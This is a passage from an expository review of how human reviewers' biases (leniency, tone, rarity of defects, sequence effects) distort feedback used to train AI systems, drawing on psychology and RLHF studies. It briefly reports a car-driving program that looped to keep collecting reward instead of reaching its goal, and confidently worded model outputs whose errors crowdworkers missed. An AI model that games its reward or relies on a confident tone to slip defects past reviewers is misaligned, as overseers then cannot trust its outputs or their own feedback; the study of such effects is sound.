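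Some of the positive messages were guidance rather than verdicts. Fifteen of the 18 trainers rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint to pick it up. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal later argued in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that negative messages, too, express a wish about the next action as well as a judgement of the last one.

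Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found an even more consistent surplus of positive reward when they reexamined two of their experiments, in which people had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers had programs that couldn't clear ten lines a game. A surplus for programs this weak is better evidence of leniency than a surplus for competent ones would be. It is still indirect, because a program that plays badly overall may make many acceptable moves, and Knox and Stone compared total rewards, not verdicts on good and bad moves.

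### Leniency toward everything or toward some outputs

Reviewers' lean toward approving can be uniform across outputs or feature-dependent, favouring outputs with a particular trait such as a confident tone. A uniform lean raises approval rates but doesn't change how outputs rank against each other. A feature-dependent lean can put a defective output above a good one, and a reward model can then learn to favour the trait.

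A uniform lean toward approving can still do harm when a program adds up rewards over many steps. Knox and Stone built a reward model from the feedback of each of the 19 people who had trained the car, then had a program learn to maximize the total predicted reward, counting future rewards in full. With all 19 models, the program ended up with the worst possible score on the task. In the five cases that Knox and Stone inspected, the car kept circling through the same states because each circuit earned a little more reward and reaching the goal would have ended the rewards. Programs that considered only the immediate reward did much better. Rewarding each step of an agent's work could create the same incentive, though a single verdict on a finished answer doesn't.

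*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that certain features of an output make reviewers lean toward approving it. The researchers had five language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then marked whether each of 1,500 outputs contained various kinds of error. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the models actually made, the researchers checked about 300 outputs themselves for each kind of error. The results for factual errors, excluding refusals, were as follows.

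| Hidden instruction | Outputs crowdworkers flagged | Outputs experts flagged | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The last column divides the crowdworkers' rate by the experts' rate. This equals the hit rate H if the experts were right and the crowdworkers never flagged a good output, so the true hit rates were probably lower. The authoritative outputs had the most errors of the three tones, but the crowdworkers flagged the fewest errors in them. Complexity had no comparable effect on the crowdworkers' judgements of factual accuracy.

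The experts' rates are imprecise, because each is based on about 15 errors or fewer if the 300 outputs were spread evenly over the five versions. The cautious instruction also made the models refuse 24% of requests, which removed many outputs from that row. But the crowdworkers' and experts' rates moved in opposite directions as the tone became more assertive, which is hard to attribute to a real difference in accuracy. Acquiescence can't explain the low rates either, because the crowdworkers had to answer "yes" to report an error. Effort is a more plausible explanation. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, which is a lot of work for £0.60 per pair of outputs, and they may have relied on a confident tone instead.

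These overall rates don't show whether a confident tone moves the criterion or lowers sensitivity. Even if it only moves the criterion, the measured d′ falls somewhat, as it does whenever the criterion varies. The larger problem is that defects get through more often when the output sounds confident. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who has a c of 1 for confident outputs and 0 for cautious ones approves 50% of the defective confident outputs and only 16% of the defective cautious ones.

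### What reviewers think the system can do

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's beliefs about an AI system's abilities affect their feedback. Some participants first watched a simulated self-driving car handle traffic well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no such video. All then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Participants who had seen the crashes chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis excluded 121 of the 259 participants, nearly all for failing quality checks, and used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The study measured choices between pairs, so it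 is only indirectly relevant to approval.

Letting beliefs about a system's abilities influence approval isn't always a bias. Dandekar and colleagues argue that people should judge behaviour by what the system will be able to do after training, since a fast route along a cliff is a good choice only for a driver who can stay on it. They tested this with simulated labels for a program that crossed a grid with cliffs, and the labels that assumed the program's true reliability led to better scores. When the program moved reliably, labels that assumed reliable movement led to an average score of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for labels that assumed it would move at random half the time. When it did move at random half the time, the averages were −8.5 and −7.4 respectively.

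When reviewers judge a finished answer, their belief about a system's ability works more like an estimate of how common errors are, so leniency toward a system that seems reliable is sensible as long as the belief is right. In the greenhouse gas experiment, many workers had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and those with more negative attitudes rejected more figures, both wrong and right, and were more accurate. Beck and colleagues conclude that sceptics detect errors more reliably, but four of the seven figures that counted toward accuracy were wrong, which favoured workers who rejected more readily. If few figures had been wrong, the same sceptics might have scored worse than the enthusiasts. Workers' early experience of the supposed AI system, whose first three figures were either all right or all wrong, made no clear difference.

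### Who gives feedback

Paid annotators judge what they receive, but users decide whether to respond at all. Let a be the share of users who approve of an answer, r₊ the chance that one of them presses a button, and r₋ the chance that a user who disapproves does. Then

observed odds of approval = a/(1 − a) × r₊/r₋.

Suppose 70% of users approve. If 1% of the approving users and 4% of the others leave a rating, only 37% of the ratings are positive. If those rates are swapped, 90% are positive. Different response rates can skew the ratings this much even when no user misjudges anything or applies a lenient standard.

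If the ratio r₊/r₋ is the same for every answer, it adds a constant to the reward model's scores, as a uniform lean does. If happy users are more likely to respond to some answers than to others, the effect is like that of a feature-dependent lean. The hearts in Meta's experiment probably had this problem, since users seldom sent one after a refusal, even a justified one.

People can also become more or less willing to respond as they watch a system learn. Sophie's trainers gave more messages per action as the session went on, which Thomaz and colleagues attribute to the trainers realizing that their feedback was working. Differences between early and late feedback may therefore reflect changes in how readily people respond as well as changes in the system's behaviour.

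Recruiting paid reviewers creates a similar problem. Only 39% of the people Beck and colleagues surveyed about AI came back for the annotation task, so the researchers filled the remaining places with new recruits. The new recruits approved about as many wrong figures as the returning workers who viewed AI more favorably.

### When approval is evidence of bias

A high approval rate alone is not evidence of bias. Reviewer 1 has no bias (c = 0) but approves 81% of outputs when 5% are defective. Users may approve nearly every action a coding agent proposes because most of those actions are good. A high rate of mistaken approvals isn't evidence of bias on its own either, because a reviewer who flips a coin approves half of all defective outputs without leaning either way.

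Giving reviewers a mix of items known to be good and items known to be defective can reveal a lean. When half the suggestions were flawed, the students who didn't have to give reasons had a c of about 0.6, a lean toward acceptance. The best c would have been 0 if accepting a flawed suggestion and rejecting a good one were equally bad. But nobody had told the students that half the suggestions were flawed, and accepting a bad one in a class exercise had little consequence for them, so the lean may have been reasonable.

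Randomly assigning reviewers to different conditions can show what influences their verdicts, even without an answer key. If reviewers approve the same outputs more often when rejecting takes an extra step, the extra step has affected their verdicts, though this doesn't show which group is closer to the right standard. The influence of tone is harder to test, because asking a model for a different tone can also change the facts in its answer. A cleaner experiment would present the same true and false claims in confident and hesitant wording. If confident wording made reviewers reject fewer true claims and fewer false ones, by similar amounts on the z scale, it would have moved their criterion. If they rejected fewer false claims but as many true ones as before, it would also have lowered their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

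## How the rarity of bad outputs changes what reviewers reject

The share of outputs that are defective can change a reviewer's verdict on an output even if that output, the interface and the instructions stay the same. Reviewers who rarely see a defect may begin to miss the few that remain, or to reject outputs they would once have approved. Psychologists have produced both effects in the laboratory, and which one occurs seems to depend largely on whether people learn whether their answers were right.

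### Why people miss rare targets

In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search displays for a target that was only sometimes present. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists later studies that found it with luggage scans, mammograms and road hazards, and among medical professionals in clinical settings. In a review of AI outputs, approving an output corresponds to reporting that a display contains no target.

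Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before identifying something as a target and give up sooner when they haven't found one. In their data, the decision criterion and the time taken to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but sensitivity (d′) and the time taken to find a target did not. Likewise, when faults are rare, a reviewer checking a long code change could read a faulty line and judge it good enough, or approve the change before reaching that line.

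Eye tracking partly supports early quitting. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, people who miss a rare target often never looked at it, and incomplete search explains more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, a study of dynamic search, rejects early quitting as the explanation for that kind of task. Early quitting should also lower d′, as it did for the reviewer in the earlier example who left 30% of outputs unread. The stable d′ therefore suggests that most of the effect comes from people demanding more evidence. This inference is uncertain because the usual formula can make a more lenient reviewer look more skilled, which would hide a real loss of skill.

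### What the experiments show together

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance at a prevalence of 40–60% with performance at 1–30%, usually 2–5%. The paper measured the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

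For the criterion, g was −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. The difference is the medium-prevalence value minus the low-prevalence value, so the negative sign means that people leaned much further toward "absent" when targets were rare. For sensitivity, g was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, which is compatible with no change. These values are in standard deviations, not units of c. If individual criteria had a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, a g of −1.80 would mean that c rose by 0.54.

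The shift was larger when the two prevalence levels were further apart. Neither professional expertise nor the kind of image made a reliable difference, although the data on simple shapes were too sparse to judge.

Feedback after every trial was associated with a criterion shift 0.97 larger (p = 0.034). This is rather weak evidence on its own, because Caruso and colleagues ran 24 such tests and found two significant results, when about one would be expected by chance. Feedback at the end of a block of trials had no detectable effect, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

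Smaller studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, which can be a sign that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are the more likely cause. The range they predict for future studies, from −3.50 to −0.10, is entirely negative, which is a good reason to trust the direction of the effect but not its size. They could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the rest lacked data, and the true average may well be smaller than 1.80.

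Reviewers may also be more likely to miss the rarest kinds of defect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the rare ones may have been harder to see. If the result carries over to reviewing AI outputs, reviewers could catch most of a model's frequent formatting errors but miss most of the very rare cases where it leaks a phone number.

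### When missing defects is rational

A reviewer who misses more defects when they are rare isn't necessarily making a mistake. In the earlier example with 5% of outputs defective, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 was right most often with a c of about 1.47. The line is then 2.47 standard deviations above the middle of the good curve and 0.47 above the middle of the defective one. So

F = 1 − Φ(2.47) ≈ 0.7%, and H = 1 − Φ(0.47) ≈ 32%.

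Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are defective. The reviewer makes about 40 errors, approving 34 defective outputs and rejecting about 6 good ones. Reviewer 1, whose c is 0, makes 160 errors on the same outputs, approving 8 defective ones and rejecting 152 good ones. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the reviewer who misses about two-thirds of the defects does better than Reviewer 1.

This changes if a mistaken approval is r times as bad as a mistaken rejection. The total harm is then 34r + 6 if reviewers demand more evidence before rejecting, and 8r + 152 with a c of 0. The two are equal when r is about 5.6. Most people would put r far above that for a defect that could expose someone's medical records, and the criterion that gives the fewest errors would then be much too lenient.

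By this standard, people in search experiments may shift their criterion too little. Suppose that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's participants made both kinds of error equally often when half the displays contained a target. Their 7% miss rate then implies a d′ of about 2.95. At 1% prevalence, the most accurate criterion would be (ln 99)/2.95, or 1.56, and someone who used it would miss 53% of the targets, while the participants missed only 30%.

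People also respond to the consequences of a miss. Kunar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the low-prevalence effect shrank when people earned money for correct answers and lost it for missing a target. In one of their own, people searching mammograms missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried to reduce the effect by mixing in trials with known targets, and Kunar and colleagues tried falsely telling people that they were missing many cancers.

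### When a rare category expands

Other experiments have found the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots increasingly rare for some students, until only 6% of dots came from the blue half of the range. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who kept seeing the same mix did not.

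Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change and tried to eliminate it. It persisted when they told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when they asked people to be consistent, and when they paid them for consistency. Making blue dots more common reversed the effect, so that people called fewer dots blue.

The last of their seven studies comes closest to an approval signal. Participants acted as an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. After 96 proposals, some participants began to see fewer unethical ones. By the final 48, these participants were rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start, which means their c had fallen. Participants who saw a stable mix did not start rejecting more of them.

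It is hard to tell which of these rejections were errors, because the researchers ordered the proposals by other people's ratings of how ethical they were, and an ambiguous proposal may have no right answer. The study does show that participants' standards moved, since they judged similar proposals differently depending on what else they had been reading.

### How feedback decides the direction

The two effects come from different kinds of task, but the difference between searching a display and judging a single item can't fully explain them, as Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. Online workers judged coloured dots in two rounds, one with feedback after every answer and one without. In each round, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots. After the drop, the 51 people in the analysis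 called fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more dots blue when they didn't. d′ stayed about the same in both rounds.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor their errors when they get feedback, and otherwise monitor how often they give each answer. Reviewer 1, for example, rejects 84% of defective outputs and 16% of good ones. When half the outputs are defective, this reviewer rejects half of everything and makes both kinds of error equally often. When only 10% are defective, the reviewer rejects 23% of outputs, and 90% of the errors are mistaken rejections. Without feedback, the reviewer notices only that rejections have become less frequent, may suspect carelessness, and starts to reject borderline outputs. A reviewer who gets feedback notices the mistaken rejections and starts to approve borderline outputs.

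*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes another explanation for concept change, range-frequency theory, which doesn't require people to monitor their own answers. According to this theory, people judge an item by its position among the items they have recently seen. When blatant defects become scarce, a borderline output is therefore among the worst a reviewer has recently seen. As support, Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 study in which Levari extended the range of the rare category so that borderline items kept their relative position, and the effect shrank or disappeared. They nevertheless doubt that concept change is universal, because in judgements of body size it appeared for women's bodies but not for men's.

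They also trained a small neural network on correctly labelled items while one category became rare. When they tested it on a similarly uneven mix, it recognized nearly all of the common items but only 61% of the rare ones. A learner trained on correct answers to minimize its errors thus ends up favouring the common category, as people given feedback do.

With more realistic material, people still become more lenient as targets become rare if they get feedback, but they don't reliably become stricter without it. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) had 25 novices and 21 medical professionals look for blasts, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukemia. When the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became more lenient with feedback, though c rose less among the professionals. Without feedback,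 c didn't change reliably in either group. Among novices who had not yet received any feedback, it fell from 0.04 to −0.09, a small shift toward strictness that could easily be due to chance.

The effect of feedback also continued after the feedback stopped. Novices who completed the feedback round first then began a round without feedback, in which half the cells were again blasts at first. Their c was still about 0.9 and showed no sign of falling over the 120 cells before blasts became rarer again. The professionals leaned toward "not a blast" even if they started without feedback. Lyu and colleagues suspect that they brought this habit from their work, where blasts are rare.

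Checking identity documents is also an approve-or-reject task. In the first experiment of *You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020), 91 students compared faces with ID cards, some of which belonged to someone else. Students who saw fewer of these mismatches accepted a larger share of them, even though they had to wait four seconds after accepting a mismatched card and only two after rejecting a genuine one. In two further experiments, with photographs taken months or years apart, feedback made the effect worse. Evidence on face matching without feedback is mixed. In their review, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite two studies in which people became more willing to report a mismatch when mismatches were rare, while Weatherford and colleagues found no significant shift.

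Results for road hazards fit the pattern least well. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed experiments in which drivers watched clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether they had seen a hazard. Other drivers had rated how dangerous each clip looked, from 0 to 1. When hazards fell from 50% of clips to 4%, the danger rating at which people were equally likely to answer "hazard" or "no hazard" rose by 0.30 with feedback. Without feedback, the shift was smaller, at 0.13, but did not reverse. Caruso and colleagues summarize this study as finding a low-prevalence effect only with feedback, but the shift without feedback was statistically significant.

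Song and Wolfe also found that, even with full feedback, drivers missed at least twice as many of the most dangerous quarter of hazards when hazards were rare. This weakens the idea that people would still notice the most serious cases. When drivers could correct their answers, the overall shift was still 0.28, which is evidence against the idea that most misses are slips by people who have got used to pressing the same key. Correction may have helped somewhat with the most dangerous hazards, though.

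*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) again found that the effect of prevalence differed with and without feedback, this time in a letter-search task. With feedback, 106 people missed more targets and gave up sooner when prevalence was 20% instead of 80%. Without feedback, 98 people missed about as many targets at either level, but at 20% they reported more targets that weren't there. This extends the dot results to visual search, although the experiments with and without feedback used different people.

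Feedback probably matters because it shows people how rare the targets are, which they can also learn in other ways. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite work in which people who knew the prevalence were more inclined to answer "absent" even without feedback. Yet Levari and colleagues' participants counted more shades as blue even after a clear warning that blue dots would become rarer. They weren't told how much rarer. What counts as blue is also less clear than what counts as a cancer cell, and concept change seems to be strongest where the standard is vague.

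### Reviewing a model that improves

As an AI system improves during training, its defects become rarer, so its reviewers face conditions similar to those in these experiments. The participants judged dots, cells, faces and traffic rather than AI outputs, so the results are only indirect evidence of how reviewers would respond.

Suppose that training reduces the share of defective outputs from 50% to 5%, and that three reviewers keep a d′ of 2 throughout. All three start with a c of 0 and approve half of the outputs. As defects become rarer, the first reviewer counts more outputs as defective, and their c falls to −0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. The second keeps a c of 0, and the third moves to the criterion that gives the fewest errors.

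| Criterion after the improvement | Mistaken approvals per 1,000 outputs | Mistaken rejections per 1,000 outputs | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3 | 293 | 66% |
| 0 | 8 | 152 | 81% |
| 1.47 | 34 | 6 | 98% |

The share of good outputs has risen from 50% to 95% in every case. A developer who judged progress by approval rates would see a modest gain with the reviewer at −0.5 and an almost perfect model with the reviewer at 1.47. The second impression describes the average output more accurately, but the reviewer at 1.47 approves 68% of the remaining defects.

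Whether real reviewers become stricter or more lenient probably depends on what they learn about their own verdicts. Annotators who rate open-ended answers often have no answer key to learn from, and "helpful" is at least as vague as "blue", so they are the most likely to become stricter or keep the same standard. Reviewers who receive regular corrections, or who know that the model is now right 95% of the time, are more likely to become lenient.

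Programmers who review code from an AI agent get partial feedback. They may find out when code they accepted fails, but they seldom learn whether code they rejected would have worked. One of the road experiments used a roughly similar setup, giving feedback only after missed hazards. The shift toward "no hazard" was 0.23, smaller than with full feedback but still considerable. A programmer may learn from a long run of accepted code that works that bugs are rare, even if every correction they receive is about a bug they missed.

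The order in which defects disappear could also matter. If training removes the blatant defects first, range-frequency theory predicts that reviewers will start to treat borderline outputs as defective, because nothing worse is left to compare them with. Levari and colleagues would call only some of these changes mistakes. A shopper can sensibly accept a speckled banana as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a radiologist should not widen the definition of a tumour because tumours have become rare. Similarly, developers may welcome reviewers who expect clearer writing from a better model, but would not want the definition of a privacy leak to depend on how many leaks a reviewer saw that week.

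Song and Wolfe similarly conclude that as roads become safer, the remaining hazards may be especially difficult to deal with. The comparison with AI training is limited, though, because prevalence in the laboratory usually changed within a single session, and the same person saw both levels. A model may improve over weeks or months, and reviewers who join late have never seen its earlier mistakes. Any leniency or strictness they bring must come from elsewhere, such as other AI systems they have used or what the developer has told them about this one.

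## How earlier items influence the next verdict

Prevalence influences verdicts over a long run of items, but a single earlier item, or the verdict on it, can also influence the next verdict. Psychologists call this a sequence effect. For example, a reviewer who has just approved an excellent summary may judge an ordinary one more harshly or more leniently.

### Four effects that people confuse

Anchoring pulls a judgement toward a number or suggested answer that the person saw beforehand. Assimilation moves a judgement toward the previous item, and contrast moves it away. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a random sequence should alternate, so that after several heads a tail is due. After a few approvals, a reviewer who reasons this way expects a defect in the next output before looking at it.

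| Effect | After approving an excellent output | After narrowly approving a poor one |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on a suggested answer | toward the suggestion | toward the suggestion |
| Assimilation | approval more likely | rejection more likely |
| Contrast | rejection more likely | approval more likely |
| Gambler's fallacy | rejection more likely | rejection more likely |

Contrast and the gambler's fallacy make the same prediction after an excellent output but opposite predictions after a poor output that the reviewer approved. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know the previous output's quality as well as its verdict. After an excellent output, contrast makes the next one seem more suspicious, while the gambler's fallacy lowers the threshold for rejecting it, and adding 0.5 to the evidence x has the same effect on verdicts as lowering the threshold by 0.5.

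### Judges, loan officers and umpires

The best-known evidence of alternation comes from people doing their ordinary jobs. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied three professions with the same equation:

Y_t = β₀ + β₁Y_{t−1} + controls

Y_t is 1 if the current decision is favourable and 0 if not, and Y_{t−1} is the decision before it. If cases arrive in random order and people judge each on its merits, β₁ is 0. A negative β₁ means decisions alternate too much.

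The first group was 357 US immigration judges, who made 150,357 asylum decisions. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges hear them in order of arrival. Judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it to the previous applicant than after denying it. Some judges grant or deny almost every application from certain countries, so their previous decision can have little effect on the next. Among the less extreme judges, the drop was 3.3 points when the two cases were of the same type and fell on the same day. After two grants in a row, these judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum than after two denials, a large difference given an average grant rate of 29%.

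In an experiment in India, the loan officers reviewed real past applications, six per session in random order, and their decisions were checked against the bank's records. Officers who earned 20 rupees for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad, were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the one before. Among those who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in other sessions, the drop was 23 points, enough to reverse about 9% of decisions. In this group, the drop was only 5 points when pay depended on accuracy. Across all the pay schemes, officers were 7.5 points less likely to approve after two approvals than after two rejections.

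This result is weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helps than it seems, because under the weak incentive officers never earned anything for rejecting a loan. Officers who felt obliged to reject a few loans anyway may have spaced those rejections out, which would look just like the gambler's fallacy.

The experiment also had a minor flaw. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans, so the next loan was good 60% of the time after a good one and 80% of the time after a bad one. Accurate officers would therefore have approved more often after a rejection than after an approval, even if their earlier decisions had no influence on them. These officers were less accurate, approving 78% of good loans and 62% of bad ones, so the flaw accounts for only about 0.6 of the 8 points.

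The third data set covers about 1.5 million baseball pitches the batter didn't swing at, so the umpire called a strike or a ball. A tracking system recorded where each pitch went. For pitches in the same place, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their last call had been a strike, and 1.3 points less likely after calling two strikes in a row than after calling two balls in a row. The effect was 10 to 15 times as large near the edge of the strike zone as for obvious pitches.

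Chen and colleagues explain that last result with a model in which people combine an expectation about the next case with what they see of it. Suppose a reviewer knows that half of all outputs are defective, but wrongly treats them as draws from a small batch of ten. After approving one, the reviewer believes that five of the remaining nine, or 56%, are defective. After rejecting one, the reviewer believes that 44% are. With a d′ of 2, the best criterion for those beliefs is −0.11 after an approval and 0.11 after a rejection, and the reviewer rejects the next output 53% and 47% of the time, respectively. With a d′ of 1, defects are harder to see and the reviewer relies more on the expectation. The rejection rates are then 58% and 42%, and the gap between them is about three times as large.

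The results did not fit two other explanations the researchers tested, that judges and umpires were filling a private quota and that umpires were making up for bad calls. With a quota, the share of recent approvals would have mattered but not their order, yet the latest decision mattered most. Umpires making up for bad calls would have alternated more after their mistakes, but they alternated less.

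Contrast was harder to rule out. It predicts that, for the same previous decision, a stronger previous case makes a favourable decision less likely. Chen and colleagues found no reliable effect of this kind among judges or loan officers, but their measures of quality were imperfect. Umpires were slightly more likely to call the next pitch a ball after an obvious strike, which fits contrast but also fits a version of the gambler's fallacy in which people react more strongly to cases they are sure about. The difference matters less when training an AI system on such verdicts, because under either explanation the label depends on the previous item.

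### Why laboratory judgements often repeat

In simpler tasks, people tend to repeat their earlier answers. Feigin, Baror and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual decisions are biased toward relevant prior choices*, asked people whether something shown briefly on a screen was left or right of centre. After a series of judgements mostly in one direction, people leaned the same way on the next one, even if they had to press different keys. Earlier judgements of colour had little effect on these decisions. In *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making*, 37 people tended to repeat their answers although the items came in random order, and an answer's influence lasted for three trials.

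Psychologists call the influence of recent items on a judgement serial dependence, and it also appears in judgements of taste. In *Love at second sight*, Taubert, Van der Burg and Alais (2016) imitated a dating app by asking 16 women to classify faces as attractive or unattractive. The women were more likely to call a face attractive when the previous face was attractive.

The directions differ partly because two opposite influences can operate at once. In *Opposing serial effects of stimulus and choice in speech perception*, listeners' judgements moved away from the sounds they had heard and toward the choices they had made. An analysis that leaves out earlier choices can miss this. *Laws of concatenated perception* likewise reports that judgements moved away from earlier pictures when people had only looked at them, and toward earlier pictures when people had to make a decision about each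 one. A 2021 study of faces, described in The Conversation's *Dating apps*, also found that judgements moved away from the previous face when people had viewed it without rating it. Shan, Hajonides and Myers (2025), in *Attractive serial dependence arises during decision-making*, describe a two-stage model in which the senses adapt to what they have just registered and exaggerate how the next item differs from it, and a later decision stage pulls the answer back toward what came before.

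An earlier item's influence also depends on how far back it was. The 23 participants in *A Bayesian and efficient observer model* reported the angles of striped patterns, and their answers shifted toward the angle of the previous pattern but away from the angles of older ones.

None of this explains the judges and umpires, who decided every case and should therefore have repeated their verdicts. A common explanation of attraction is that the world is stable, so what someone sees now probably resembles what they saw a second ago. Loan files don't have that continuity, and a loan officer may have firm ideas about what a normal mix of good and bad applications looks like. This is plausible, but *Between repulsion and attraction in serial biases* questions whether stability can explain even the laboratory results. The paper replicated an experiment that found repulsion in a simple memory task.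 Speed isn't a good explanation either, because umpires decide as quickly as people in laboratories do. A better test would present the same items to some people as successive views of one thing and to others as separate cases.

### How to test for a sequence effect

Suppose two reviewers see the same 12 outputs and have the same level of suspicion, x, about each one. The steady reviewer rejects whenever x is above 1. The alternating reviewer starts with the same threshold but lowers it to 0.5 after an approval and raises it to 1.5 after a rejection. A means approve and R means reject.

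| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion x | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Steady | A | A | R | R | A | R | R | A | A | R | A | R |
| Alternating | A | R | R | A | R | R | A | A | R | R | A | R |

The test compares how often a reviewer rejects an output after an approval with how often they do so after a rejection. The alternating reviewer rejects four of five outputs after an approval and three of six after a rejection, a gap of 30 percentage points. But the steady reviewer also has a gap, of 27 points, rejecting four of six after an approval and two of five after a rejection, purely because of the order in which the outputs happened to arrive.

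Drawing outputs at random from a large pool solves this problem only over many verdicts, as the steady reviewer's gap shrinks toward zero. If half the pool is defective and d′ is 2, the alternating reviewer's gap approaches 24 points, with 62% of outputs rejected after an approval and 38% after a rejection. The standard error of the gap is about 1/√n for n verdicts, or 10 points for 100 verdicts and 1 point for 10,000. An effect as small as the umpires' would therefore be undetectable in one annotator's weekly work.

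Even a large gap can reduce accuracy only modestly. The alternating reviewer is right 81% of the time and the steady one 84%. The difference is small because most of the changed verdicts are on borderline outputs, where a change sometimes corrects a mistake.

Pooling verdicts from reviewers with different approval rates makes reviewers falsely appear to repeat their previous verdict. If one reviewer approves 90% of outputs and another 50%, and earlier items influence neither, their combined verdicts show 76% approval after an approval and 57% after a rejection. Chen and colleagues therefore controlled for each person's other decisions. A reviewer whose standard changes slowly over time will also seem to repeat verdicts.

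Suppose every reviewer is an alternating reviewer and sees the outputs in the order of the table. They all reject output 3, which raises their line to 1.5, so they all approve output 4. If output 4 had followed an approval, they would all have rejected it. The reviewers agree perfectly, but their labels can't show whether output 4 passed because it was good or because it followed a rejection. Adding more reviewers doesn't help, because only an answer key or a different order can separate the two explanations.

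### Order effects in annotation

Text annotators also tend to alternate their answers in some yes-or-no tasks. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) reanalysed labels from crowdworkers who judged whether one sentence followed from another, or which of two events came first. They controlled for experts' answers and excluded workers who gave every item the same label. In the sentence task, the odds of a "true" label were about 17% lower after another "true" than after a "false". In the event task, the corresponding drop was 40%. Neither effect was statistically significant when all workers were included.

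The order of questions about a single item also matters. In an experiment from *Improving labeling through social science insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when asked about it first, and in 39.3% when they first had to say whether the tweet was offensive. Perhaps those who had already called a tweet offensive reserved "hate speech" for something worse. The size of the effect is uncertain. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which reports the earlier figures, made a similar comparison in its own experiment with 917 annotators and found rates of 29.6% and 28.2%.

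Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) used the data from that later experiment in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* and found that annotators were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the 50th tweet in a batch as hateful than the first. They suspect fatigue or boredom, but all 15 annotators of a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so the data can't separate the effects of contrast, assimilation, learning and tiredness. The difference may also be due to chance. Because the order was fixed, the 44,550 labels contain only 3,000 independent placements, and the tweets near the start may have happened to be slightly more hateful.

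An item's rank among earlier ones may also matter, as in range-frequency theory. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, give this idea a mathematical form:

y_t = x(t, r_t) + ε_t

Here y_t is the score of the item in position t, r_t is its rank among the first t items, with higher ranks for better items, and ε_t is noise. The function x, which is unrelated to the evidence x above, increases with rank. The first item always has rank 1 out of 1, so its expected score is the same whatever its quality.

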